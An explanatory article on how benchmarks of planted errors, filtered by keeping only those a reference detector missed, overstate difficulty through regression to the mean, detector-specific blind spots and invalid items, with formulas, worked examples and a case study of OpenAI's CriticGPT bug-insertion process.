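# Regression to the mean and detector-specific hardness in filtered sets of planted errors

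## What a filtered error set is and why its difficulty can mislead

A filtered error set is a collection of deliberately inserted mistakes, minus those that a chosen checker caught. Researchers use such sets to measure how well people, and AI systems that review text or code, find flaws. The mistakes that remain look hard, and many of them are. But some remain only because the checker happened to miss them during filtering, and others would be easy for a different checker to catch. The effect of chance here is an example of regression to the mean, in which items selected for an extreme noisy score tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

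### Why researchers plant errors

A planted error is a flaw that someone inserts on purpose into an otherwise acceptable text, answer or program. Counting how often reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing where the mistakes are, and natural ones rarely come with that information. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that retraction notes for papers are often ambiguous and may not identify the exact error, and that annotation by hand is slow and costly (one earlier project obtained 91 errors from 83 papers).

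A researcher who plants an error has the original passage, the altered passage and usually an explanation of what is wrong, so it is easy to count how many errors a detector catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code because a rater who knows the bug can tell more easily whether a critique found it.

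### The filtering pipeline

Designs differ in detail, but most filtered sets come out of a process like this one:

1. A person or a language model (a program trained to continue text) takes an acceptable original, inserts an error and records what changed.
2. Often a second person or model checks that the change really is an error.
3. A reference detector examines the altered version without seeing the record. This is the critic, judge or panel whose misses decide which planted errors the designers keep, and each run of it for that purpose is a filter run.
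4. A scoring rule compares the detector's output with the record and counts a catch or a miss.
5. The designers discard the caught errors. The survivors form the filtered error set, usually under a label such as "hard", "subtle" or "challenging".

Xi and colleagues used the language model GPT 5 in nearly all of these roles for the smaller of the two parts of their benchmark. It wrote errors into machine-learning papers, screened them, and then, in a fresh session, searched each altered paper for the error. That search alone cut the set from 1,358 errors to 632. Because the model's output varies, the researchers expected that repeating the process would remove a few more errors, but they ran it only once because of the cost and did not measure how many.

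Researchers filter planted errors because such errors are often too easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve AI models the same 42 hardware designs with two sorts of bug: real ones, which other models had produced while trying to write the design, and planted ones, each a single small edit such as a swapped operator. Pooled over the twelve models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and only 9 of 504 planted ones. A test on which reviewers catch 98% of the errors leaves almost no room to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Discarding the errors that a competent detector catches is an easy way to make room.

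Other kinds of screening do not carry the same risk. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes *FinED-Bench*, a set of planted errors in financial documents. GPT-4o and then five experts checked the errors to remove unsuitable ones, and nobody kept an error because a detector had missed it. Designers can also grade difficulty in advance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used errors inserted at set levels of severity, and for almost every system the average detection rate rose from the subtle errors to the blatant ones. Such a label may reflect poor judgement about what is subtle, but it does not depend on how a detector performed on one particular run.

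### Why a critic can catch an error once and miss it the next time

Each pairing of a detector with an error has a detection probability, which is the chance that the detector catches the error on one run under fixed conditions (the same model version, instructions and settings). A filter run yields only a single catch or miss, not the probability itself.

For a language model, the probability can be far from both zero and one. The model writes its critique piece by piece, scoring the possible next words and usually drawing one at random in proportion to the scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the model always takes the top-scoring word, but in practice its output still varies. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds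 numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the critique may end up discussing a different paragraph.

How much this matters depends on the task. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts, at temperature zero and on a pinned model version, and then repeated the run. The overall score moved by about one point, yet the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. The changes clustered on close calls, with 43.4% of outcomes changing where a separate run had ended in a tie and 5.5% where the judge's preference was strongest. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026)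 reports a similar split for another judge, with 80% of items receiving the same verdict every time across ten reruns on 50 prompts. Error detection probably also has a stable majority and an unstable minority of items, but these percentages should not be applied to it because the judges were comparing answers rather than looking for errors.

Studies of repeated searches for errors differ on how consistent the findings are. Ten identical security scans in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, found more stability. Of the 158 reference vulnerabilities that models found at least once, they found 134 in all five runs, and most of the variation was in extra reports that matched no reference finding. The models missed each of the other 24 in at least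 one run, and a filter that used only that run would have kept the vulnerability as hard.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a small study of planted code defects, found both noise and stability in repeated attempts. Two versions of a review pipeline sent byte-identical prompts in their opening round, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. Kwon did not verify that the model version and settings matched, so chance may not explain the whole gap. In 21 of the study's 32 combinations of case and pipeline, the three repeats either all caught the defect or all missed it.

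Mahmud concludes that reviewers' errors are systematic, because the same model gave five identical votes on 93 to 94% of items and majority voting did not improve accuracy. This is fair evidence that not every miss is random. But the figure covers all items, including easy ones the model judged correctly, while a filter keeps only misses. If misses are rare, the few items on which the model's votes vary can still account for a large share of them.

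### Regression to the mean

If you toss a hundred fair coins once each and keep the ones that land tails, you will have about fifty coins, all with a perfect record of tails. If you toss those coins again, about half will land heads. The coins have not changed between tosses. Their record was perfect only because they were selected for the result of a single toss.

The scientist Francis Galton noticed the pattern in seeds, where large parents produced offspring smaller than themselves and very small parents produced larger ones. His 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* reported the same pattern in people, with adult children deviating from average height by two-thirds as much as their parents did, on average.

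Coins are the extreme case, because they are all alike and only chance separates heads from tails. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes this case as regression all the way to the mean. Planted errors differ in difficulty, so they should regress only part of the way. On average, the kept errors will be harder than the discarded ones but easier than an unbroken record of misses suggests.

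A medical example is closer to filtering. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated two blood-pressure readings for each of 1,000 untreated people. At the first reading, 285 of them had high blood pressure. At the second, the average of those 285 had fallen by more than 2 millimetres of mercury, although the average of the whole group had barely moved. The apparent improvement arises because nobody follows up the other 715, some of whom would now have high readings. Filtering leaves out similar cases, because the designers discard some errors that the detector caught by luck and would miss on another run. Without those errors in the set, the surviving ones can only become easier on average on a second run, or stay as they were.

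The problem arises wherever people select on a noisy result. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines it on leaderboards, where sorting models by score selects for favourable noise as well as ability. Mahmud assembled a "Hard" set of 22 module pairs that at least half of the twelve models got wrong, more often by rejecting correct code than by missing a bug. Mahmud offers the set as a target for future models and explicitly says it is not an unbiased estimate for the twelve used to select it.

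### Four reasons why an error survives

A miss on a filter run looks the same in the data whatever caused it. It can have four quite different causes, and a single error may survive because of more than one.

An error may survive the filter by chance, meaning that the same detector would often catch it on another run. Only this kind of survival produces regression to the mean.

The detector may instead have a blind spot. If it lacks some piece of knowledge or passes over some type of passage, it will keep missing the error however often it runs. *The History Is the Detector* makes this distinction for security scans, where repetition recovers some misses but cannot make up for missing detection knowledge. If other detectors or people catch the error, its difficulty is detector-specific hardness. Yorke's experiment suggests how much the choice of model can matter. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Google's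 Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than repeating GPT-4.1 did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that judges agreed with themselves more often (86%) than with one another (76%). The gap between AI systems and people may be wider still. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs, although that comparison covers everything they flagged, not just planted errors.

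Some errors are difficult for nearly everyone, perhaps because spotting them takes a long calculation or a comparison of distant passages. Shared hardness is this difficulty that persists across different detectors, including human raters. Most readers take "hard" to mean shared hardness, and a designer usually hopes to have captured it.

The remaining possibility is an invalid item, a planted "error" that either is not an error or cannot be found from the material shown. Filtering concentrates such items because a good detector catches the genuine errors and correctly reports nothing for the rest. In Mahmud's audit, six of 120 supposedly buggy modules worked just as the correct version did and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six made up 5% of the modules but half of all the missed bugs. Before the audit, bugs from one source had looked like a blind spot, with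 most models missing 30 to 50% of them, but all of those misses came from three of the invalid items.

### What happens on a second look

Two questions follow for any filtered error set. What happens on a retest, a fresh run on the kept errors that played no part in selecting them? And what happens when a different detector, or a person, looks for the same errors? The expected answers depend on why the error survived:

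| Why the error survived | Same detector, run again | Other detectors and people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance miss | Often catches it | May catch it or miss it |
| Blind spot of the reference detector | Misses it again | Often catch it |
| Shared hardness | Usually misses it again | Usually miss it too |
| Invalid item | Has no real error to find | Have no real error to find |

No published study appears to have answered the retest question by rerunning a filtered error set under the filter's own conditions, so most of the evidence on it is indirect. Even answers to both questions would not distinguish a very hard error from an invalid one, because every detector would keep missing both. Litvak's seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information from a paper, and a reader who never saw the original may or may not have been able to notice the gap. Settling such a case requires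 someone to use the record of what changed to check whether the flaw can be detected from the altered text alone.

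## How much hardness one noisy miss can show

A filtered error set contains only errors that the reference detector missed, so the detector's catch rate on it is 0%. If the detector caught 58% of the errors in the full pool, the set looks 58 percentage points harder for it than the pool. Only part of that drop would persist on a retest, and how much depends on how widely the errors differ in detection probability.

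In an invented example with a pool of 100 errors, the reference detector has a 0.9 chance of catching each of 40 easy errors, a 0.5 chance for each of 40 middling ones and a 0.1 chance for each of 20 hard ones, so it catches 58 on average. The counts below are also averages, and the results of any single filter run would vary around them.

### A retest after one miss

On one filter run, the detector misses 4 of the easy errors, 20 of the middling ones and 18 of the hard ones. These 42 errors form the filtered set. On a retest, the detector has the same chance of catching each error as before, so on average it catches 3.6 of the easy ones, 10 of the middling ones and 1.8 of the hard ones. That makes 15.4 out of 42, or 37%. With only 42 errors, the result of a single retest would typically be within about seven percentage points of that.

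The filter made the set harder, lowering the detector's catch rate from 58% to 37%. It kept 18 of the 20 hard errors and only 4 of the 40 easy ones. But the detector still catches more than a third of the errors in the filtered set, all of which it missed the first time.

The general rule needs only two steps. Write d for the detection probability of an error and m for the average of d over the unfiltered pool. An error survives one filter run with probability 1 − d. If runs are independent given the error, the chance that the detector misses it and then catches it on the retest is (1 − d) × d. Averaging this product over the pool (written E) and dividing by the share of errors that survive gives

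retest rate = E[d(1 − d)] / (1 − m)

The average of d² equals m² plus the variance of d, which is the average squared distance of d from m. Substituting that in gives

retest rate = m − Var(d) / (1 − m)

In the example, Var(d) is 0.0896, so the retest rate is 0.58 − 0.0896/0.42, or about 0.37, which matches the count. If every error had the same detection probability, the variance would be zero and the retest rate would return fully to m, as with the coins. The variance would be largest, at m(1 − m), if the detector were certain to catch some errors and certain to miss the others, and the retest rate would then be zero.

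Software engineers reached this result long before anyone filtered errors with language models. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) asked what to expect from running the same fault-finding procedure twice on one program. They worked with the probability of a miss instead of a catch, but the variance term is the same. They explain that the two runs can be entirely independent for any one fault but are dependent for a fault picked at random, because a miss on one run is evidence that the fault is hard to find, which makes a miss on the other run more likely.

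The formula also splits the apparent drop. In the example the drop from 58% to zero is 58 points, of which 21 remain on the retest. The real share is therefore

Var(d) / [m(1 − m)]

which here is 37% (that it matches the retest rate is a coincidence of these numbers). The other 63% was luck on the filter run. "Real" in this sense means only that the difficulty persists for the same detector under the same conditions.

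A single filter run cannot show what the real share is. A pool in which all 100 errors had a detection probability of 0.58 would also leave 42 survivors on average, yet the detector would catch 58% of them on a retest. Because both pools give the same kind of data after one run, estimating Var(d) takes repeated runs on at least some of the errors, ideally before filtering.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, observed the same pattern in real data from a different setting. They reanalysed a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent can load. For each pairing of an agent with a task, they set aside one run per condition and used the remaining runs to select the pairings where skills appeared to hurt. Skills lowered performance in those pairings by an average of 56.2 points on the runs used for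 selection, but by only 9.9 points on the runs set aside. The change of −9.9 points is still clearly below zero (95% interval −16.8 to −2.7), so selection had found some harm, but far less than the runs used for selection suggested. Zhang and Long warn against reading the ratio of the two figures as the fraction of harm that is real, because the selected pairings mix different effects.

### More than one filter run

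A designer can run the reference detector several times before deciding which errors to keep. Keeping only those it misses on all three of three runs removes nearly all the errors that survive by luck. Keeping any error it misses at least once in three runs lets in more of them than a single run does. McAleese and colleagues used a rule of this looser form at OpenAI.

| Detection probability | Unfiltered pool | One miss in one run | Three straight misses | At least one miss in three |
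|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 0.04 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 14.6 | 20 |
| Errors kept | 100 | 42 | 19.6 | 65.8 |
| Caught on a fresh run | 58% | 37% | 20% | 44% |

Keeping only the errors that the detector misses three times in a row leaves about 20, most of them hard, and the detector catches 20% of them on a retest. The looser rule leaves about 66, of which the detector catches 44%. It keeps nearly every hard error, but also 35 of the 40 middling ones and about a quarter of the easy ones. The label "missed by the detector" would be true of every error in all three sets.

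Under the looser rule, the detector caught many of the surviving errors once or twice during filtering, so its catch rate on them averages 36% over the three filter runs. The rate rises to 44% on a fresh run, which is a smaller rise than the one from zero to 37% after a single miss. The looser set therefore shows less regression to the mean, even though it is easier for the detector.

For straight misses there is a compact formula if the detection probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from zero to one, with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). When both are below one, most of the errors sit near the ends, so the detector nearly always catches them or nearly always misses them. When both are large, the errors crowd around the mean. The height of the curve at d is proportional to d^(a−1) × (1 − d)^(b−1). An error survives k straight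 misses with probability (1 − d)^k, and multiplying the two simply raises b by k. The survivors therefore follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b + k, and

retest rate after k straight misses = a / (a + b + k)

Subtracting this from m shows that a share k/(k + a + b) of the apparent drop is real. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a matching weight for images that people had selected by noisy votes.

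Half of the drop is real once the number of misses, k, equals a + b. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the invented 100-error pool has a of about 1.0 and b of about 0.7, so the real share is 37% after one miss and 64% after three. The Beta formula puts the retest rate after three misses at 21%, against 20% from the direct count. The two estimates diverge as misses accumulate. No error in the pool has a detection probability below 0.1, so the pool's retest rate cannot fall below 10%, but the Beta distribution includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so its retest rate keeps falling toward zero. Two or three runs provide little information about probabilities that low.

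### How noisy language models are in practice

Statisticians call the ratio Var(d)/[m(1 − m)] the intraclass correlation. It measures how alike repeated results on the same item are, from zero (pure chance) to one (perfect repetition). Any study that reports this correlation for catches and misses therefore also gives the real share after one miss. The retest rate is m × (1 − the correlation).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it for 16 models writing solutions to 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems.

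Gemini 3 Flash passed 81% of its runs and had the lowest correlation, so by the formula it should solve about a third of the problems it had failed once. Qwen-Turbo passed 35% and had the highest correlation, so it should solve only about 2%. Scores on a set filtered by Gemini 3 Flash's failures would therefore regress a good deal, while scores on a set filtered by Qwen-Turbo's would hardly regress at all, even though Gemini 3 Flash is much better at programming.

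Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a Beta distribution fits. They estimated it on half of the problems and used it to predict the share of the other half that a model would pass on all five runs. The predictions were off by 7.9 points on average, about the same as carrying over the share observed in the first half (7.7 points). Averaged over many such splits, the Beta predictions were off by only 1.6 points. This supports the Beta distribution as a description of the pool, but not as a precise forecast for a small set.

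Judging answers resembles finding errors more than writing programs does. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models ten times whether a proposed answer to a problem was correct. On a set of 150 items, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions. They computed it separately for right and wrong answers, so the difference between those groups does not inflate it. At these levels, ten verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones, so a designer learns little from repeating the question.

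The invented pool, at 0.37, is noisier than any of these systems. If error detectors behaved like the judges in this study and caught 58% of the pool, they would catch between 4% and 29% of the errors that survived one filter run. Extra filter runs would also matter less. With a correlation of 0.93, the real share is already 93% after one miss and rises only to 98% after three.

These figures may not carry over. A critic searching a long paper for an unspecified flaw has many more places where its runs can diverge than a judge comparing one answer with a reference, which is a short, defined task. The correlation also depends on the pool of problems, not only on the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that problems of middling difficulty would lower it, and a designer who tries to plant subtle errors may be producing problems of that kind.

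### A different detector on the same survivors

Suppose another detector, B, examines the errors that the reference detector missed. Write e for B's detection probability on an error and m_B for the average of e over the unfiltered pool. An error still survives with probability 1 − d, but B now catches it with probability e. The same averaging gives

B's rate on the survivors = m_B − Cov(d, e) / (1 − m)

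The covariance Cov(d, e) is positive when errors that are easy for one detector tend to be easy for the other. It replaces the earlier variance. Filtering on one detector makes the set harder for B only to the extent that the same errors tend to be hard for both.

In the example, suppose B catches the easy, middling and hard errors with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. B then catches 62% of the full pool. Among the 42 survivors, it catches 2.8 of the easy errors, 12 of the middling ones and 9 of the hard ones, or 57%. The filter removed 58 of the 100 errors and reduced the reference detector's catch rate to zero, but it reduced B's by five points.

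None of B's fall is regression to the mean, because B's runs played no part in the selection. The right comparison is therefore with the part of the reference detector's drop that persists on a retest. Both are divided by 1 − m, which cancels and leaves

carry-over = Cov(d, e) / Var(d)

Here the carry-over is 0.0224/0.0896, or exactly one quarter, so 5.3 of the 21.3 points of real hardness carry over to B. The other three quarters are detector-specific hardness relative to B. The fraction that carries over could be quite different for another detector or a human rater. For human raters, e is the chance that a randomly chosen rater catches the error.

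The carry-over is the slope of the straight line that best predicts e from d, which is different from the correlation between them. In the example the correlation is perfect because e rises linearly with d, but the carry-over is only a quarter because B's chances differ so little from one group to the next. A filter built on one detector can therefore have little effect on another, even when the order of difficulty is the same for both. The slope can also exceed one, if B's chances vary more steeply than the reference detector's do.

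Littlewood and colleagues derived the covariance result for two different fault-finding procedures, extending to fault detection an idea from Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They emphasise that the covariance can be negative when one procedure tends to catch the faults that the other tends to miss, which is what engineers hope for when they combine inspection with testing. In a filtered error set, negative covariance would make the supposedly hard survivors easier for the second detector than the pool as a whole. If B's probabilities in the example were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 instead, B would catch 58% of the pool and 63% of the survivors.

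Filtering also distorts comparisons between detectors. On the full pool, B leads the reference detector by four points, 62% to 58%. On the filtered set, B scores 57% and the reference detector scores zero in the filter run by construction, so the comparison is unfair. Retesting the reference detector raises its score to 37%, but the comparison is still unfair. B appears to lead by 20 points because the filter selects directly for errors that are hard for the reference detector, and selects for errors that are hard for B only to the extent that the two detectors share weaknesses.

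### Invalid items accumulate

An invalid item has a detection probability of zero, so it passes every filter run while the valid errors around it drop out.

If five such items are added to the 100 valid errors, they make up 5% of the pool. After one miss, 42 valid errors remain and the invalid items are 11% of the set. After three straight misses, they are 20%. A stricter filter removes more of the errors that were missed by chance, but it also raises the share of invalid items. Requiring at least one miss in three raises that share only to 7%, but only because it keeps so many easier errors.

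Five per cent is a reasonable guess. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to look for likely wrong labels. It flagged 4% of the items it fitted in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, 12% in the "Code-Hard" part of RM-Bench, and under 1% in the school mathematics set GSM-MC. The flagged labels are suspected mistakes, not confirmed ones, but the figures suggest that the starting share varies a great deal between sets.

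*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists other sources besides wrong labels: faulty grading, ambiguous questions, and items that test some skill other than the intended one. Zhang and Long describe a task with a hidden grading requirement. It asked for an earthquake's distance, and the grader accepted only answers within 0.01 kilometres of a reference value that depended on a particular map projection. Only the optional skill folder named the projection. Agents averaged 5% without the folder and 77% with it. A filter based on the unaided agents' failures would probably have kept this task as very hard.

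Invalid items distort both quantities above. They lower the reference detector's retest rate, from 37% to 33% after one miss in the example, which makes more of the hardness look real. They also make the hardness look more shared. With the five invalid items included, B falls from 59% on the pool to 51% on the survivors, and the carry-over rises from 25% to 37%, even though neither detector's behaviour on valid errors has changed. Statistics on catches and misses cannot correct for this, so somebody has to check the surviving items.

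### Where the model breaks down

All of these results assume that each error has a stable detection probability, that runs on the same error are independent, and that catches are scored correctly. Each assumption can fail in ordinary practice.

If a detector returns identical output every time, its detection probabilities are all zero or one, the retest rate is zero, and by the formula the whole drop is real. This is correct but of limited use, because the output may have depended on a near-tie between two words, and a trivial change to the instructions might have reversed it. Repeating the test under the same conditions would never reveal this kind of luck.

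Setting the temperature to zero makes a detector's verdicts more consistent, but some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a small study with 29 questions, the average share of verdicts that differed from a judge's majority choice fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A designer who filters at temperature zero with one wording may therefore mistake a miss caused by that wording for a stable blind spot.

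Changing the instructions between the filter run and the retest in effect creates a different detector, so the covariance formula applies instead of the variance formula. Pooling such runs as repeats can also bias the estimate of the detector's noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) fitted a single intraclass correlation per model across 32 prompt configurations and compared it with a more detailed analysis. The two agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of 15 models. For Llama-3.2-3B they differed by 0.12 because that model's accuracy dropped in the configurations with two worked examples, so its 32 configurations were not interchangeable.

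Runs can also fail to be independent for reasons the experimenter can't see. If a provider returns a stored response to an identical request, the retest repeats the filter run's miss and the error looks harder than it is. If the provider changes the model between the two runs, the retest measures a different detector. Zhou and colleagues name both risks and could not rule out either in their own data. A temporary fault that spoils a whole batch of filter runs has the opposite effect under a "three straight misses" rule, because all three misses then have the same cause.

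If scoring mistakes fall at random, a scorer that is too strict makes a filtered set easier, while one that is too lenient only makes it smaller. Suppose the scorer overlooks one genuine catch in ten during filtering. The filter then keeps about 48 errors instead of 42, and the extra ones are mostly easy or middling, so the detector's true retest rate rises from 37% to 41%. If the scorer instead credits one miss in ten as a catch, the filter discards a tenth of the survivors in every group. That leaves about 38 errors with the same mix as before, and the true retest rate stays at 37%. Mistakes that are not random can have a different effect. If the scorer rejects the same correct finding on every run, perhaps because the record describes the flaw badly, the error behaves just like an invalid item, and each further filter run makes such errors a larger part of the set.

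## OpenAI's inserted bugs and the one-miss-in-three rule

In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques of code. Most of the training code contained bugs that contractors had inserted by hand. OpenAI asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues called the process "tampering". It is an early example of selecting planted errors by whether a language model misses them, and the rule was lenient because a bug could qualify even if the critic caught it in two of the three attempts.

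The critic was meant to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Their ratings are used to train the model to produce answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explained that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as the model improves, which makes them harder for raters to spot. Inserted bugs also helped with rating the critiques, because contractors agreed less often about which of two critiques was better without a known bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests.

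### How the contractors worked

A contractor received a real request and ChatGPT's answer, then added a subtle bug to the code. In the paper's example, the original function returns a list of separate empty lists. The altered version repeats one empty list several times, so a change to any entry changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review, and generated several critiques of the altered code. If the critic spotted the bug, the contractor was supposed to introduce a trickier one. Otherwise the contractor submitted it.

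McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the one-miss-in-three rule. They also updated the critic twice during the months of collection, so contractors checked much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early CriticGPT. The set therefore has no single reference detector. A bug may be in the set because ChatGPT once missed it, even if the final CriticGPT would find it every time.

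The contractor who inserted a bug also decided whether a critique had caught it. A catch meant more work for the contractor, so some may have been reluctant to count a vague but correct comment as one. If so, some of the accepted bugs were easier to catch than the rule was meant to allow.

### What one miss in three requires

If the critic catches a bug with probability d in each sample, and the samples are independent, the bug passes the filter with probability 1 − d³. The table compares this with a rule that requires three straight misses.

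| Chance of a catch in one sample | Passes with at least one miss in three | Passes with three straight misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | Almost never |
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 66% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 30% | 97% | 34% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 73% |

The rule is more likely to exclude a bug than to keep it only if the critic catches that bug more than 79% of the time. Loose enforcement would have weakened the rule further.

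This leniency matters less for training than it would for a benchmark, because a critic can learn from a bug it catches half the time.

### Why the bugs still became subtler

McAleese and colleagues nevertheless report that adversarial collection (writing bugs against a live critic) made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. They don't measure the change, but it is compatible with such a weak filter because the contractors rewrote bugs that failed, rather than only discarding them from a fixed pool.

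An invented example shows how much rewriting can lower the critic's catch rate. Suppose the critic has a 0.9 chance of catching every bug that contractors first write. Discarding the failures alone would not make the set harder, since the surviving bugs would be as easy as the rest. Now suppose a contractor replaces each failed bug with one the critic catches with probability 0.6 and, if that fails too, with one it catches with probability 0.3. About 27% of the submitted bugs are first drafts, 57% second drafts and 15% third drafts. On a fresh run, the critic catches 64% of them.

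During the checks, the critic's catch rate on the submitted bugs would average only 50%. Of the apparent 40-point drop from 90%, 14 points are due to luck and disappear on a retest. The other 26 points are a real drop caused entirely by rewriting.

Contractors could also learn from the critiques they read. A contractor who has seen the critic catch several swapped operators will probably try a different kind of bug next time, and that bug may pass at the first attempt. The prospect of rejection then changes which bugs contractors insert, even when nobody enforces the rule.

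Contractors may learn this way which kinds of mistake this particular critic overlooks, rather than how to write bugs that are subtle in general, and a person could find bugs of those kinds easy. The research team's own difficulty is some evidence against that, but it is an informal impression rather than the result of a blind test.

### What people and critics caught

The researchers held back some of the inserted bugs for testing and collected critiques of them from ChatGPT, CriticGPT and people. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

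Contractors were then given a description of the inserted bug and rated on a seven-point scale whether each critique had identified it. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the critique, and nobody rated their own critiques. Raters agreed more on this question than on the others the researchers compared, such as whether a critique contained a nitpick.

Both models caught substantially more of the bugs than the people did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. The paper shows the three rates as bars without printed values. A separate chart of five model versions has an axis marked only at 70% and 80%, which suggests the models' catch rates were roughly in that range.

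If contractors had applied the rule to every bug, the critic they checked against could have caught each bug in at most two of its three samples, so its catch rate in those samples could not have exceeded 67%. Rates of 70 to 80% on fresh critiques would be consistent with regression to the mean. But they are not a retest, because CriticGPT had trained on many bugs of the same kind, and the version in the main comparison searched over 28 samples for each program before choosing a critique. ChatGPT's results are closer to a retest, but contractors had checked only part of the data against it.

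The filter also complicates the comparison between the two models, since every bug that entered the set because ChatGPT missed it counts against ChatGPT. The filter alone cannot explain CriticGPT's lead, because contractors also preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on a second set of bugs that no critic had filtered. But preference depends on more than catching the bug, and CriticGPT's critiques also contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

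Selecting bugs that a critic had missed at least once should have favoured the human reviewers, but they still caught far fewer than the models did, so the filter does not explain the models' lead. The lead would probably be at least as wide on unfiltered bugs from the same contractors, unless the process made bugs even harder for people than for critics.

McAleese and colleagues offer three explanations for the human results, in order of importance. People wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Some bugs were also hard to spot.

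Only the last of these concerns the difficulty of the bug itself, and the researchers rank it lowest. A reviewer who stops after two comments will miss easy bugs as well as hard ones. A gap in library knowledge is like a model's blind spot, and a different group of programmers might not have that gap. The researchers say it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models, and they present their reviewers only as typical of the contractors OpenAI used.

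Because the critiques differ in length, the catch rates also compare reviewers at different levels of caution. The researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug, and that models which invented more problems also caught more real ones. The human critiques contained far fewer false claims and nitpicks than the models'. A person who listed every suspicion would presumably have caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

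### What a claim of carry-over to people would need

The low human catch rate does not show that checking bugs against a critic made them harder for people to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers caught 30% of the filtered bugs. The published results fit a case where they would have caught 60% of bugs inserted without the check, so the check halved their success, but also one where they would have caught the same 30%, so it added no difficulty.

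Deciding between them would require catch rates on unfiltered inserted bugs. The same contractors would write bugs without access to a critic, and the same pool of reviewers would examine them with the same tools and about the same amount of time. A fresh run of the critic on both the filtered and unfiltered bugs would show how much the original process had lowered the critic's catch rate. Comparing that drop with the drop in the reviewers' catch rate would show how much of the added difficulty carried over to the reviewers. Outsiders cannot do this with the original bugs because OpenAI did not release the dataset, which it had built from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT.

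An appendix reports a rough test of whether cases that are hard for one kind of AI detector are also hard for another. The researchers trained classifiers, which they called discriminators, to judge whether code had been tampered with. They then took the 10% of cases on which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them. If the critics' usual rate was around 70 to 80%, these cases were harder than average for the critics too. Both detectors were language models trained on tampered code, so the result is only weak evidence about whether cases that are hard for models are also hard for people.

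### Bugs that a person had already caught

The second test set, the Human Detected Bugs, consists of ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers took programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These bugs are in the set because a person caught them, so people unsurprisingly find them easier to catch.

In the appendix's comparison of the two sets, human critiques were more often comprehensive on the detected bugs, meaning that they left out no clear and severe problem, and the inserted bugs received higher severity ratings. These measures are not independent, because a critique that misses a serious bug is not comprehensive, while one that misses only a minor bug may still be.

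Selection alone can produce a large gap between caught and missed errors. In the previous section's invented pool of 100 errors, the detector, if run again, would catch 73% of the errors it had caught once and 37% of those it had missed once. Besides selection, OpenAI's two sets differ in severity and in origin, since contractors wrote one and ChatGPT produced the other. The appendix comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of checking bugs against a critic.

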